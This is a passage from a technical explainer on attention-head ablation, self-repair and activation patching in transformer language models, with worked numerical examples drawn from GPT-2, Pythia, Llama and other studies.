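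The 85.5% could reflect redundancy, meaning that when one head is missing another takes over its function. The same pattern can also arise when the heads' contributions simply add up, because the answer flips only when the score crosses a threshold. Suppose "red" leads "blue" by 3 logits and four heads each add 1 to the lead. Removing any one head leaves a lead of 2, so the answer stays the same. Removing all four puts "blue" ahead by 1, even though no head compensates for another. Lietzow and colleagues found that removing single heads reduced the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, which fits this explanation. Redundancy could contribute as well, and so could self-repair, in which later components change to offset part of the loss. Comparing the loss in logits from removing the group with the sum of the losses from removing each head would help to distinguish simple addition from these other effects.

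### Redundancy and synergy

Two heads are redundant if either one is enough for the model to answer correctly, and synergistic if the model needs both.

| | Either head is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with neither | 0 | 0 |
| With A only, or B only | 1 | 0 |
| With both | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of removing one | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of removing both | 1 | 1 |

Single-head ablation is misleading in both cases. When either head is enough, removing one has no effect, so neither seems to matter. When both are needed, removing either one causes the full drop in performance of 1, so the two effects add up to twice the largest possible drop.

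To detect an interaction between two heads, researchers compare the effect of removing both with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. When either head is enough, removing both has an effect of 1 and removing just one has no effect, so the difference is 1 − (0 + 0) = +1. When the model needs both heads, removing either one has the same effect as removing both, so the difference is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. So when researchers remove heads from a working model, a positive difference indicates redundancy.

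They can also start from a model with neither head and add them. When either head is enough, adding both gains 1, but the separate gains add up to 2, a difference of −1. When the model needs both, adding both gains 1 and adding either by itself gains nothing, a difference of +1. The signs have switched, and a positive difference now indicates synergy. Writing $v$ for performance with a given set of heads, the difference when adding is

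$$I = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{neither})$$

and the difference when removing is exactly $-I$.

Researchers don't always label these cases consistently. Jain and colleagues removed pairs of heads and called a pair synergistic when the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects, as with heads 22.9 and 22.3 (0.032 against 0.018). In the table above, this is the pattern of two heads that can replace each other. Jain and colleagues called heads 22.10 and 22.11 strongly redundant because their joint effect was only 0.004, against a sum of 0.019. They explained this as the heads compensating for each other, but compensation would make the joint effect larger than the sum.

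Even with the labels exchanged, those numbers are hard to interpret. Jain and colleagues measured effects by KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities moved and is never negative. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change. If two heads push the output equally far in the same direction without interacting, removing both doubles the change and quadruples the divergence, so the joint effect is twice the sum of the separate effects. If they push equally far in opposite directions, the joint effect is close to zero. The ratios for all six pairs they list lie between 0.16 and 1.74, so heads whose effects on the output simply add could produce any of them.

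### When heads only work in threes

Three heads can depend on one another in a way that no pair reveals. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* for a model with three inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1 (a three-way XOR). To remove an input, they replace it with a random 0 or 1. If one, two or all three inputs are random, the output is right only half the time, so the average error is 1/2. Starting from no inputs, adding one or two therefore doesn't reduce the error, but adding all three brings it down to 0.

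Many methods summarise interactions with one number per pair, positive for synergy and negative for redundancy. Aghilar and colleagues show that, for this function, some standard versions give every pair a score of 0, which hides the cooperation. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as scores of +1/4 or −1/4, which look like pairwise effects that don't exist. The theorem covers this function and does not prove that pair scores always fail.

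As an alternative, they give each input, or each head, three numbers. The gain from a head is how much performance improves when researchers add it to a given set of other heads. Let $\pi$ be its gain when added to none of the others, and let min and max be its smallest and largest gains over all possible sets. Then

$$U = \min, \qquad R = \pi - \min, \qquad S = \max - \pi$$

A head's unique contribution $U$, redundancy $R$ and synergy $S$ add up to its largest gain. In the two-head example, a head that can replace the other has $R = 1$ and $S = 0$, while a head that depends on the other has $R = 0$ and $S = 1$. Each input of the three-way XOR has $U = 0$, $R = 0$ and $S = 1/2$.

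Aghilar and colleagues applied this to ten heads from the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small. They tried all 1,024 combinations of keeping some of the ten and mean-ablating the others, and measured the logit difference each time. For pairs of heads, they recorded the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy that appeared with any combination of the other eight:

| Pair of roles | Number of pairs | Average synergy | Average redundancy |
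|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

This fits the circuit well, since duplicate-token and induction heads do the same job and one can replace the other. S-inhibition heads rely on induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads, so in those pairs each head is more useful when the other is present. The paper's caption describes heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but its numbers for name movers and for S-inhibition heads show more synergy than redundancy. Each number is the most extreme value over 256 combinations, so it does not show how two heads usually interact.

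The effect of some heads depended on which others were present. Adding head 4.11 while the other nine were ablated changed the logit difference by −0.02, but adding it to the best combination of other heads raised it by 0.44. Name mover 10.0 would have seemed harmful if tested only by adding it first, which lowered the logit difference by 0.24, but with the best combination of other heads it raised the difference by 0.78. Head 10.0 probably did worse alone because a name mover is less likely to attend to the right name without the S-inhibition heads.

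### Scoring all the heads together

Ten heads can be kept or removed in 1,024 combinations, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$, too many to test. One shortcut is to add heads in a fixed order. Rai and Ganguly (2026) did this in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a small transformer that decides whether a spray of particles came from a top quark. They measured the probability that the model ranks a random top-quark spray above a random spray from another source, so guessing would give 0.5. The full model, with 16 heads, scored 0.979. It scored 0.953 when they kept six chosen heads and zeroed the other ten.

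Head 1.3, the fifth that they added, raised the score from 0.909 to 0.947, a larger gain than from any of the three heads before it. Rai and Ganguly conclude that head 1.3 works only when the earlier ones are in place. This is plausible, but they tried only one order, so they cannot tell how much it would have raised the score if added sooner. Of 200 random sets of six heads, 8 did at least as well as the six they chose.

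Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, score every head at once. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, leave the model's own weights alone, and adjust all the gates together to make the right text as probable as possible. A gate could end up near 1 because the head is useful or because it makes no difference. To separate these cases, they add a small nudge to the loss:

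$$-\log P(\text{right text} \mid G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The function $\sigma^{-1}$ rises with the gate, so a positive $\lambda$ nudges gates open and a negative one nudges them closed. After a first fit without any nudge, they fit the gates once in each direction. This sorts the heads into three kinds:

- A facilitating head's gate stays open even when nudged closed, which suggests that the model needs it.
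- An interfering head's gate stays closed even when nudged open, which suggests that the model does better without it.
- An irrelevant head's gate follows the nudge.

Nam and colleagues checked the scores by ablation on four Llama 3 models. Removing heads with high facilitation scores made the right text less probable, removing interfering heads made it more probable, and removing irrelevant heads changed little.

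When the fit was repeated from ten random starting points, the same head often got different labels. Across all the tasks, 84% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one run. Only 0.7 to 1.5% of a model's heads were facilitating in all ten runs on syntax questions, compared with 18 to 38% on maths problems.

Redundancy would produce this result. If either of two heads is enough for the task, nudging the gates closed will shut one of them, and which one may depend on the starting point. The head that stays open counts as facilitating and the other as irrelevant, and another run can reverse the labels. Nam and colleagues infer that the models contain several sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. Some of the variation could also come from fits that settled on slightly worse solutions. Either way, a label from a single run may not describe the head's role in the intact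 model.

Gating also shares a weakness with zero ablation. A closed gate replaces the head's output with zero, and a half-open one shrinks it to a size that later components may never have received in training. Because the scores don't show what a head does, Nam and colleagues tried to narrow this down by fitting gates to preserve one ability while destroying another. In one case, they tried to stop a 3-billion-parameter model from working out a task from written instructions while preserving its ability to work it out from examples. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth, turning singular nouns into plurals. Accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%, while accuracy with examples fell only to 92%. When they tried to remove the ability to use examples and preserve the ability to use instructions, accuracy with examples fell to 0%, but accuracy with instructions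 also fell from 98% to 21%.

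## How later parts of the model compensate for a removed head

Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", but ablating it lowers the difference by only 0.1. Later components must have changed their outputs when the head was ablated, making up for the other 1.9. Because of this self-repair, a small ablation effect doesn't show that a head did nothing in the original run.

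### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while tracing the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. Although the three name movers had the largest positive direct effects on the logit difference, removing all of them reduced it by only 5%. The removal also increased the direct effects of other heads in the last three layers, and the researchers called the top eight "backup name movers".

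In the intact model, only four of these eight heads behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both. One favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of the current clause, which is the second "John".

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one backup head, 10.6, puts 0.29 of its attention on the right name in the intact model but has a direct effect of only 0.07 on the logit difference. When the name movers are removed, its direct effect triples to 0.21, while that of a randomly chosen head stays near zero. Judging 10.6 by its attention pattern would therefore overestimate its contribution in the intact model, but the pattern gives some indication of what the head can do when the name movers are gone. A ranking based only on attention from the final position separated the known backups from control heads with a score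 of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused this compensation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the model learns to work when parts are missing.

### The Hydra effect

Dropout can't be the whole explanation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one whole attention layer's output at the final position with its output on other prompts, then compared every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer before and after the replacement.

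For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation can also damage later layers that rely on it. When the researchers removed the attention output of layer 18 in one example, the attention output of layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

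Some of the compensation came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer. When an attention layer that favoured the answer was removed, they lowered it less. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated, and nearly all of that compensation came from MLP layers rather than later attention heads.

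McGrath and colleagues describe a toy model in which one component writes $x$, a later component adds $f$, and the answer's score is $x + f$.

- **Erasure:** $f$ is always $-x$. The score is 0 with the first component and 0 without it.
- **Backup:** $f$ is 0 while the first component works, and supplies the missing amount when it doesn't. The score is the same positive number either way.

Removing the first component has zero total effect with either erasure or a backup, so the total effect alone isn't enough to distinguish them. With erasure, the component's contribution never reaches the answer, whereas with a backup it produces the whole score, but something else would produce that score if the component were removed.

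### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained one kind of erasure in GPT-2 small. They studied head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, on ordinary web text and found that it mostly lowers the logits of words that earlier components predict and that already appear in the text. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

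To test this account, researchers removed everything from the head's behaviour except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. Copy suppression helps explain why a model would learn a head that lowers the right answer's score in the Mary and John sentences, because in other text the word that the model is about to copy is often wrong.

Head 10.7 attends to "Mary" because the name movers in the layer before have already written "Mary" into the residual stream, which shapes 10.7's query. When those name movers are ablated, 10.7 attends less to "Mary" and lowers the score of "Mary" less, so the score partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues added up how much the direct effects of all later heads changed after the ablation. The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the total.

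Much of the rest came from backup name movers, which respond in the opposite way. When the name movers are removed, the backups attend more to the name those heads were copying and raise its score. So in both groups, the attention weights on "Mary" depend partly on what the name movers have already written.

It is less clear what the backups respond to. Most do not seem to depend much on the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary", since they behaved much as before when McDougall and colleagues removed that part from the signal reaching their queries. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a related result in Pythia-410M, a small open model, for retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text. Completely removing these heads made the backups contribute more, but blocking only the heads' direct route into the backups did not. The backups may therefore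 be responding to changes that reach them through other components.

The same experiment removed ten retrieval heads one after another. The backups' response grew, while the strength of copy suppression fell almost to zero. Once no suppression is left, reducing it can no longer compensate for a removed head, so later removals in such a series could do more damage than earlier ones.

### Measuring self-repair

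Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the part of a logit's change that the head's own lost contribution does not explain:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct next token. Resample ablation brings this close to zero, so the direct effect changes by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and later parts of the model have made up about 60% of the loss. If the logit fell by 0.7 instead, self-repair would be about −0.2, meaning the ablation had also made later components work less well. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage.

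"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn on one million tokens of the model's training text, and repeated the test on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so the paper focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. When many of the heads in the later layers were ablated, components after them compensated, which is called self-repair. On average the compensation was incomplete, so ablation still had some effect.

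### Repair by normalisation

Pythia-1B compensated for the removal of some heads in its last layer. In that model, each layer's heads and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after the last layer's heads. The normalisation must therefore have compensated for their removal.

As before, $r$ is the final residual stream and $\sigma$ the normalisation's divisor. If $w$ is the unembedding column for the correct token, the logit is $r \cdot w/\sigma$, leaving out constants. Ablating a last-layer head changes its output by $\Delta h$ and the divisor to $\sigma'$, so the new logit is

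$$\frac{(r + \Delta h)\cdot w}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

where $\Delta\text{DE} = \Delta h \cdot w/\sigma$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Subtracting the old logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, a logit might be 15, with a lost direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ of 1.02, which means the divisor shrank by about 2%. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Self-repair is 0.5 − 0.21 = 0.29, more than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other head or MLP layer changed its output.

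Removing a head usually shrinks the LayerNorm divisor because the head's output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so the stream is shorter without it. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, the divisor shrank 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect had been positive.

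Normalisation has less effect on a logit difference than on a single logit, because the first term then multiplies the difference instead of the whole logit. With an average difference of 3.56 between the Mary and John logits and the same 2% change, the two terms are 0.07 and −0.51. The difference therefore falls by 0.44 instead of 0.5, so normalisation offsets only 0.06 of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers and models. They call this a rough indication, and it depends on how they handled extreme values. The repair on a single token was often larger than the head's whole direct effect, so they capped each token's figure at 100%, and they counted negative figures as zero. Because the 30% is a share of the direct effect, in the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and a repair of 0.3, normalisation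 would restore 0.15, or half of the repair.

### How uneven self-repair is

Apart from the normalisation, a few MLP neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, whose last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons typically lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, as the late MLP layers did in Chinchilla. The neurons involved varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

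The amount of repair also varied widely, even for the same head. It could be almost nothing on one token and more than the head's whole direct effect on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect on a token did not clearly indicate what ablation would do. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that a fixed share of every head's effect, such as 70%, is hidden.

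Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that a later head does it only if an earlier one hasn't. An experiment supports this idea. When the researchers gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started to copy names. But Rushing and Nanda note, without a systematic test, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have such replacements.

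Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that represent whether something is alive. After removing the circuit found in each of four models, the researchers repeated their search on what was left and recovered almost none of the original performance. The search could still have missed a backup spread over very many connections.

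### Compensation as a dose response

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that components which seem to compensate for a removed signal already respond to that signal in the intact model, and that removing it only changes how strongly they respond. The term "backup" suggests instead that a component does little until another one fails. A single ablation can't settle which account is right because it only compares the signal present with the signal removed, so Ahmad et al. changed the signal in steps.

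Researchers had language models judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that strongly affected the verdict. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the partner statement removed 53 to 57% of the model's margin for the right verdict.

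They place every such change on a scale called the dose. If a core neuron has the value $a$ on the original statement and $a'$ on its partner, setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

Suppose the neuron has a value of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Leaving it at 4 on the true statement is a dose of +1. Setting it to 3, halfway between, is a dose of 0 and removes the information about which statement it is. Setting it to 2 is a dose of −1 and signals the false statement. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a dose of −3, which signals the false statement more strongly than that statement itself would, rather than just removing the information.

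The same ablation can also give different doses on different texts. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of name mover 9.6 had a median dose of 0.03, close to neutral, but for 40% of sentence pairs the dose was below −1 or above +1. These differences could account for some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda saw, though they did not measure doses.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later neurons and parts of heads contributed to the right verdict at each dose. Within the range from −1 to +1, most followed a line:

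$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \text{gain} \times \lambda$$

Here $E$ is how much the component supports the right verdict, "own" is its contribution when the core is neutral, and "gain" is how strongly it responds to the core. For one neuron in Mistral 7B, own is about −0.39 and gain about −0.40. It contributes −0.79 in the intact model (a dose of +1), −0.39 at a dose of 0, and close to zero at −1. The neuron works against the right verdict at both of the first two doses, but less strongly at 0. Someone who compared only those two doses would see its contribution rise by 0.40 and might mistake it for a backup.

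Ahmad and colleagues' tests of 81 later components bear on McGrath and colleagues' toy model. As a signal weakens, the contribution of a backup that switches on when the signal fails should stay flat and then jump, while the contribution of a component that erases a fixed share of the signal should change steadily. Of the 81 components, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. The gain was negative for 52 of them, so their contribution rose as the core's signal weakened. The other 16 had a positive gain, so their contribution fell as the core's signal weakened.

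There is good evidence that the response is gradual. Lines fitted to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at +0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The evidence that it is linear is weaker, because a gentle curve predicted the same results noticeably better. Beyond −1, the response levelled off and the lines no longer fit.

### The dose law in GPT-2 small

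Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on another task using the Mary and John circuit, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where a change to the core can reach them. Seven of these followed the law, all with a negative gain. Head 10.7, the copy suppression head, had a gain of −0.89, about seven times the next largest in magnitude.

A negative gain means that a head would contribute more to "Mary" if the name movers contributed less. A backup with a negative gain can still add a little to the score of "Mary" in the intact model. Negative gains fit the finding that backups attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it. How strongly a later head responded was closely related to how well its query weights lined up with what the name movers write (a rank correlation of 0.82), but not to its key or value weights. The name movers therefore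 seem to affect later heads mainly by changing where they attend.

Two of the three exceptions, 10.1 and 10.6, are backup name movers that hardly responded. But *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that removing the name movers tripled the direct effect of 10.6. The results could differ because Ahmad and colleagues exchanged signals between sentences instead of deleting them, left name mover 10.0 alone, and measured total rather than direct effects. The dose law doesn't yet account for 10.6, one of the clearest known backups.

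Both tasks require a choice between two answers at a single position, so a signal and its opposite are easy to define. It is unclear what the dose would be when a model writes freely. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so 68 out of 81 is not an estimate of how common such responses are in general.

### Two estimates of the role of normalisation

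Ahmad and colleagues report that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, which seems to contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But the two figures measure different things:

| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | About 30%, an average | 4.5%, the highest value found |
| Share of what | The removed head's direct effect | The change in one later neuron's contribution |
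| Intervention | Replacing a head's output with one from unrelated text | Moving core neurons towards, or past, their values on the partner statement |
| Score | The logit of the correct token | The difference between "true" and "false" logits |
| Cases | Many heads, on the 2% of tokens where each mattered most | Three example neurons in three models |

The effect of normalisation depends mostly on the type of intervention. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, which makes the normalisation divisor smaller and boosts everything that remains. Swapping a value for its counterpart removes nothing, so the stream may stay the same length or grow. In half of the cases behind the 4.5%, normalisation would have changed the neuron's contribution in the wrong direction. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result doesn't carry over to deletion, where they still recommend holding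 the divisor fixed.

### Adjacent layers that cancel each other

In many models, later components partly offset earlier ones even when nothing has been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between their outputs. If the two outputs are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one wrote. Layers further apart did not show this tendency.

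To check that the second layer was reacting to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's output up or down in the second layer's input. Doubling that output made the second layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it weakened this opposition, and some layers, mostly early ones, then wrote in the direction of the missing output. The response was close to linear, as in the dose experiments.

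MLP layers did most of the cancelling, and they cancelled output from both the previous MLP layer and the attention layer just before them. A head's direct effect counts everything the head writes, including anything the next MLP layer removes, so in these models it could overstate how much of the head's output reaches the logits. The size of the error for a given head is unknown, because later layers reverse some directions almost completely and strengthen others.

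GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason, since Phi-3 applies it after its attention and MLP layers, much as GPT-2 does. GPT-2 is the model in which researchers have studied self-repair most closely, but it lacks a form of compensation that is common in newer models.

### What an experimenter can do

Researchers can ablate a head while freezing later components at their values from the original run. Comparing runs with different parts frozen shows where the compensation comes from. Suppose the correct token's logit falls by 0.5 with everything frozen, by 0.35 when only the divisor in the final normalisation step can change, and by 0.2 when everything can. Normalisation then offset 0.15 of the drop, and later heads and MLP layers offset another 0.15. Researchers can also freeze only some parts, as Anthropic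 did with the attention patterns of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The drawback of freezing is that it combines a missing head with later outputs that the model would produce only if the head were there.

Another option is to ablate heads together with their backups. Removing only the three name movers did not show how much they mattered, because the backups were still active. The backups were hard to spot beforehand, so it makes sense to remove the main heads first and then measure which others have gained influence. Removing a larger group moves the model further from its normal states, so the choice of what replaces the heads' outputs matters more. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation for this reason, and suggest path patching to change only selected routes.

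Finally, researchers can report a head's direct and total effects side by side:

| Direct effect | Total effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The head contributed to the answer, and little made up for its loss |
| Large | Small | Later components compensated, or were already cancelling its output |
| Small | Large | The head worked mainly through later components |
| Small | Small | The head was idle, was an unused backup, or worked through later components that have substitutes |

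Single-head ablation can still be useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they tend to stand out even when the model makes up for much of their loss. Ablation is more likely to miss heads near the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit, and heads in tasks where the compensation is nearly complete, as it was for the name movers.

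## Patching activations between two runs

Ablating a head removes everything its output carries, including information unrelated to the question. Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's answer changes to match the first's.

1. Choose a source prompt and a target prompt.
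2. Run the model on the source prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the target prompt and record the score.
4. Run it on the target prompt again, overwrite one activation with the saved one, and recompute everything that comes after.
5. Compare the new score with the other two.

The choice of prompts determines what the test can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Zeroing a component could hurt this answer because the component handles English, landmarks, or statements about places. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes only the language. Patching has no effect on the answer if the component responds the same way to the original prompt and the one patched from, even if the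 answer depends on that component.

### The restoration score

Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the source and the same sentence with "Mary gave" as the target. The right answer is "Mary" in the source and "John" in the target. Suppose the logit difference, always "Mary" minus "John", is 3.5 in the source run and −3.5 in the target run. After patching one head, the target run gives −0.7. The restoration score is

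$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{target}}{\text{source} - \text{target}} = \frac{-0.7 - (-3.5)}{3.5 - (-3.5)} = \frac{2.8}{7} = 0.4$$

The patch moved the model 40% of the way to the source run's result, a score of 0.4, but the model still preferred "John". A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the source run's result. Scores can be negative, or above 1 if the patch overshoots.

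A score of 0.4 may be weak evidence that the head transfers the answer. A patch that only damaged the model, so that it no longer preferred either name, would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two names' logits separately. If the head transfers the answer, the logit of "Mary" should rise, whereas damage may only lower the logit of "John".

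### Sufficiency and necessity

Researchers often call the run in which the model does the task the clean run, and the other one the corrupted run. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. The two directions can give opposite results when two heads are redundant or synergistic:

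| | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | Restores the answer | Changes nothing |
| The model needs both A and B | Changes nothing | Breaks the answer |

Restoring heads one at a time therefore misses synergistic heads, while corrupting them one at a time misses redundant ones.

"Sufficient" also has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech, because the rest of the model still runs and has all the information that the two prompts share. The clean activation of a late component also reflects what earlier components computed. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron uses both words to raise the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its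 clean value already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone does nothing, since "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting either one in the clean run breaks the answer.

The faithfulness test for circuits is stricter because it ablates the heads outside the circuit. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, also zeroes the MLP layers outside the circuit.

Patching groups of heads can reveal effects that single patches miss. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to be honest or to lie about whether statements were true. They then replaced heads' activations in the honest run with the same heads' average activations from the lying run. Patching most heads individually had little or no effect, but patching a handful of the most influential ones together produced most of the shift towards lying. Patching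 the same number of random heads produced almost none.

### Patching the output, the pattern or the values

A head output combines attention weights with values, so there are three different things to patch. If the subscripts mark which run each part comes from, the head writes one of the following in the patched run:

- **Whole output:** $A_{\text{source}}\,V_{\text{source}}\,W_O$
- **Pattern only:** $A_{\text{source}}\,V_{\text{target}}\,W_O$
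- **Values only:** $A_{\text{target}}\,V_{\text{source}}\,W_O$

Of the three, only the pattern-only patch tests the attention weights themselves.

To see how far apart the results can be, consider an idealised name mover that puts a weight of 0.6 on the right name and 0.1 on the first mention of the other. Per unit of weight, the value of "Mary" adds 4 to the logit difference and the value of "John" subtracts 4. In the target sentence above, where the answer is "John", the head contributes 0.1 × 4 − 0.6 × 4 = −2. The table shows what it contributes after each patch, for three different source sentences:

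| Source sentence | Whole output | Pattern only | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John … John gave" | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| "John and Mary … John gave" | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| "John and Mary … Mary gave" | −2 | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, the weights account for the whole change. The source and target sentences are identical up to the second mention of a name, and GPT-2 computes the vector at each word only from that word and the ones before it. The vectors at the first "Mary" and the first "John" are therefore the same in both runs, and so are their values. In the second row, the right name is the second one in both sentences, so the weights stay the same and the values account for the change. Patching only the whole output would give the same result in both rows.

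In the third row, patching the whole output changes nothing, although the weights and the values both differ between the runs. The change in a head's output has three parts:

$$\Delta A\,V_{\text{target}}W_O \;+\; A_{\text{target}}\,\Delta V\,W_O \;+\; \Delta A\,\Delta V\,W_O$$

Here they contribute 4, 4 and −8. The head looks at a different place and finds the same name there.

A pattern-only patch requires prompts with matching positions, and its mix of weights from one run and values from another may be something the model would never produce. It also doesn't show what set the weights. To find out, researchers can patch a head's queries or keys separately, as *Retrieval and competition* did, or score a patch by its effect on the attention weight. Zhang and Nanda (2023) used the attention weight as the score for GPT-2 small in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.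 When they restored the S-inhibition heads, the name movers' attention almost returned to normal, and the restoration score was 1.04.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ran the reverse experiment. They patched the residual stream in six small models, one region of the sentence and one layer at a time, then repeated the patches with all later attention patterns frozen. Across the 18,221 places they patched, 90% of the summed effect remained. Most of the information that these patches inserted therefore reached the answer without changing where later heads attended. The share could be much lower for an early word, because the total includes patches at the last position, some in layers so late that hardly any attention remained to change.

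### Following one route

Patching a head normally affects every later component that reads its output. Path patching limits the change to one route. To test whether S-inhibition head 8.6 affects the answer through the query of name mover 9.9, researchers could proceed like this:

1. Run the target prompt with 8.6's output from the source run, keep all other heads at their target values, and save the query that 9.9 computes.
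2. Run the target prompt again with everything back to normal except 9.9's query, which they replace with the saved one.
3. Recompute everything after 9.9 and measure the score.

If the first step also freezes the MLP layers, and we ignore normalisation, the saved query is $q_{\text{target}} + (o_{\text{source}} - o_{\text{target}})W_Q$, where $o$ is the output of head 8.6. Every other component receives head 8.6's original output.

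Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that look alike when researchers patch whole components. In the first, head A affects the answer only through a later head B. In the second, A affects the answer directly, and B responds to A's output by strengthening or weakening that effect, as the copy suppression head 10.7 does with the name movers. Blocking the route through B removes A's whole effect only in the first arrangement.

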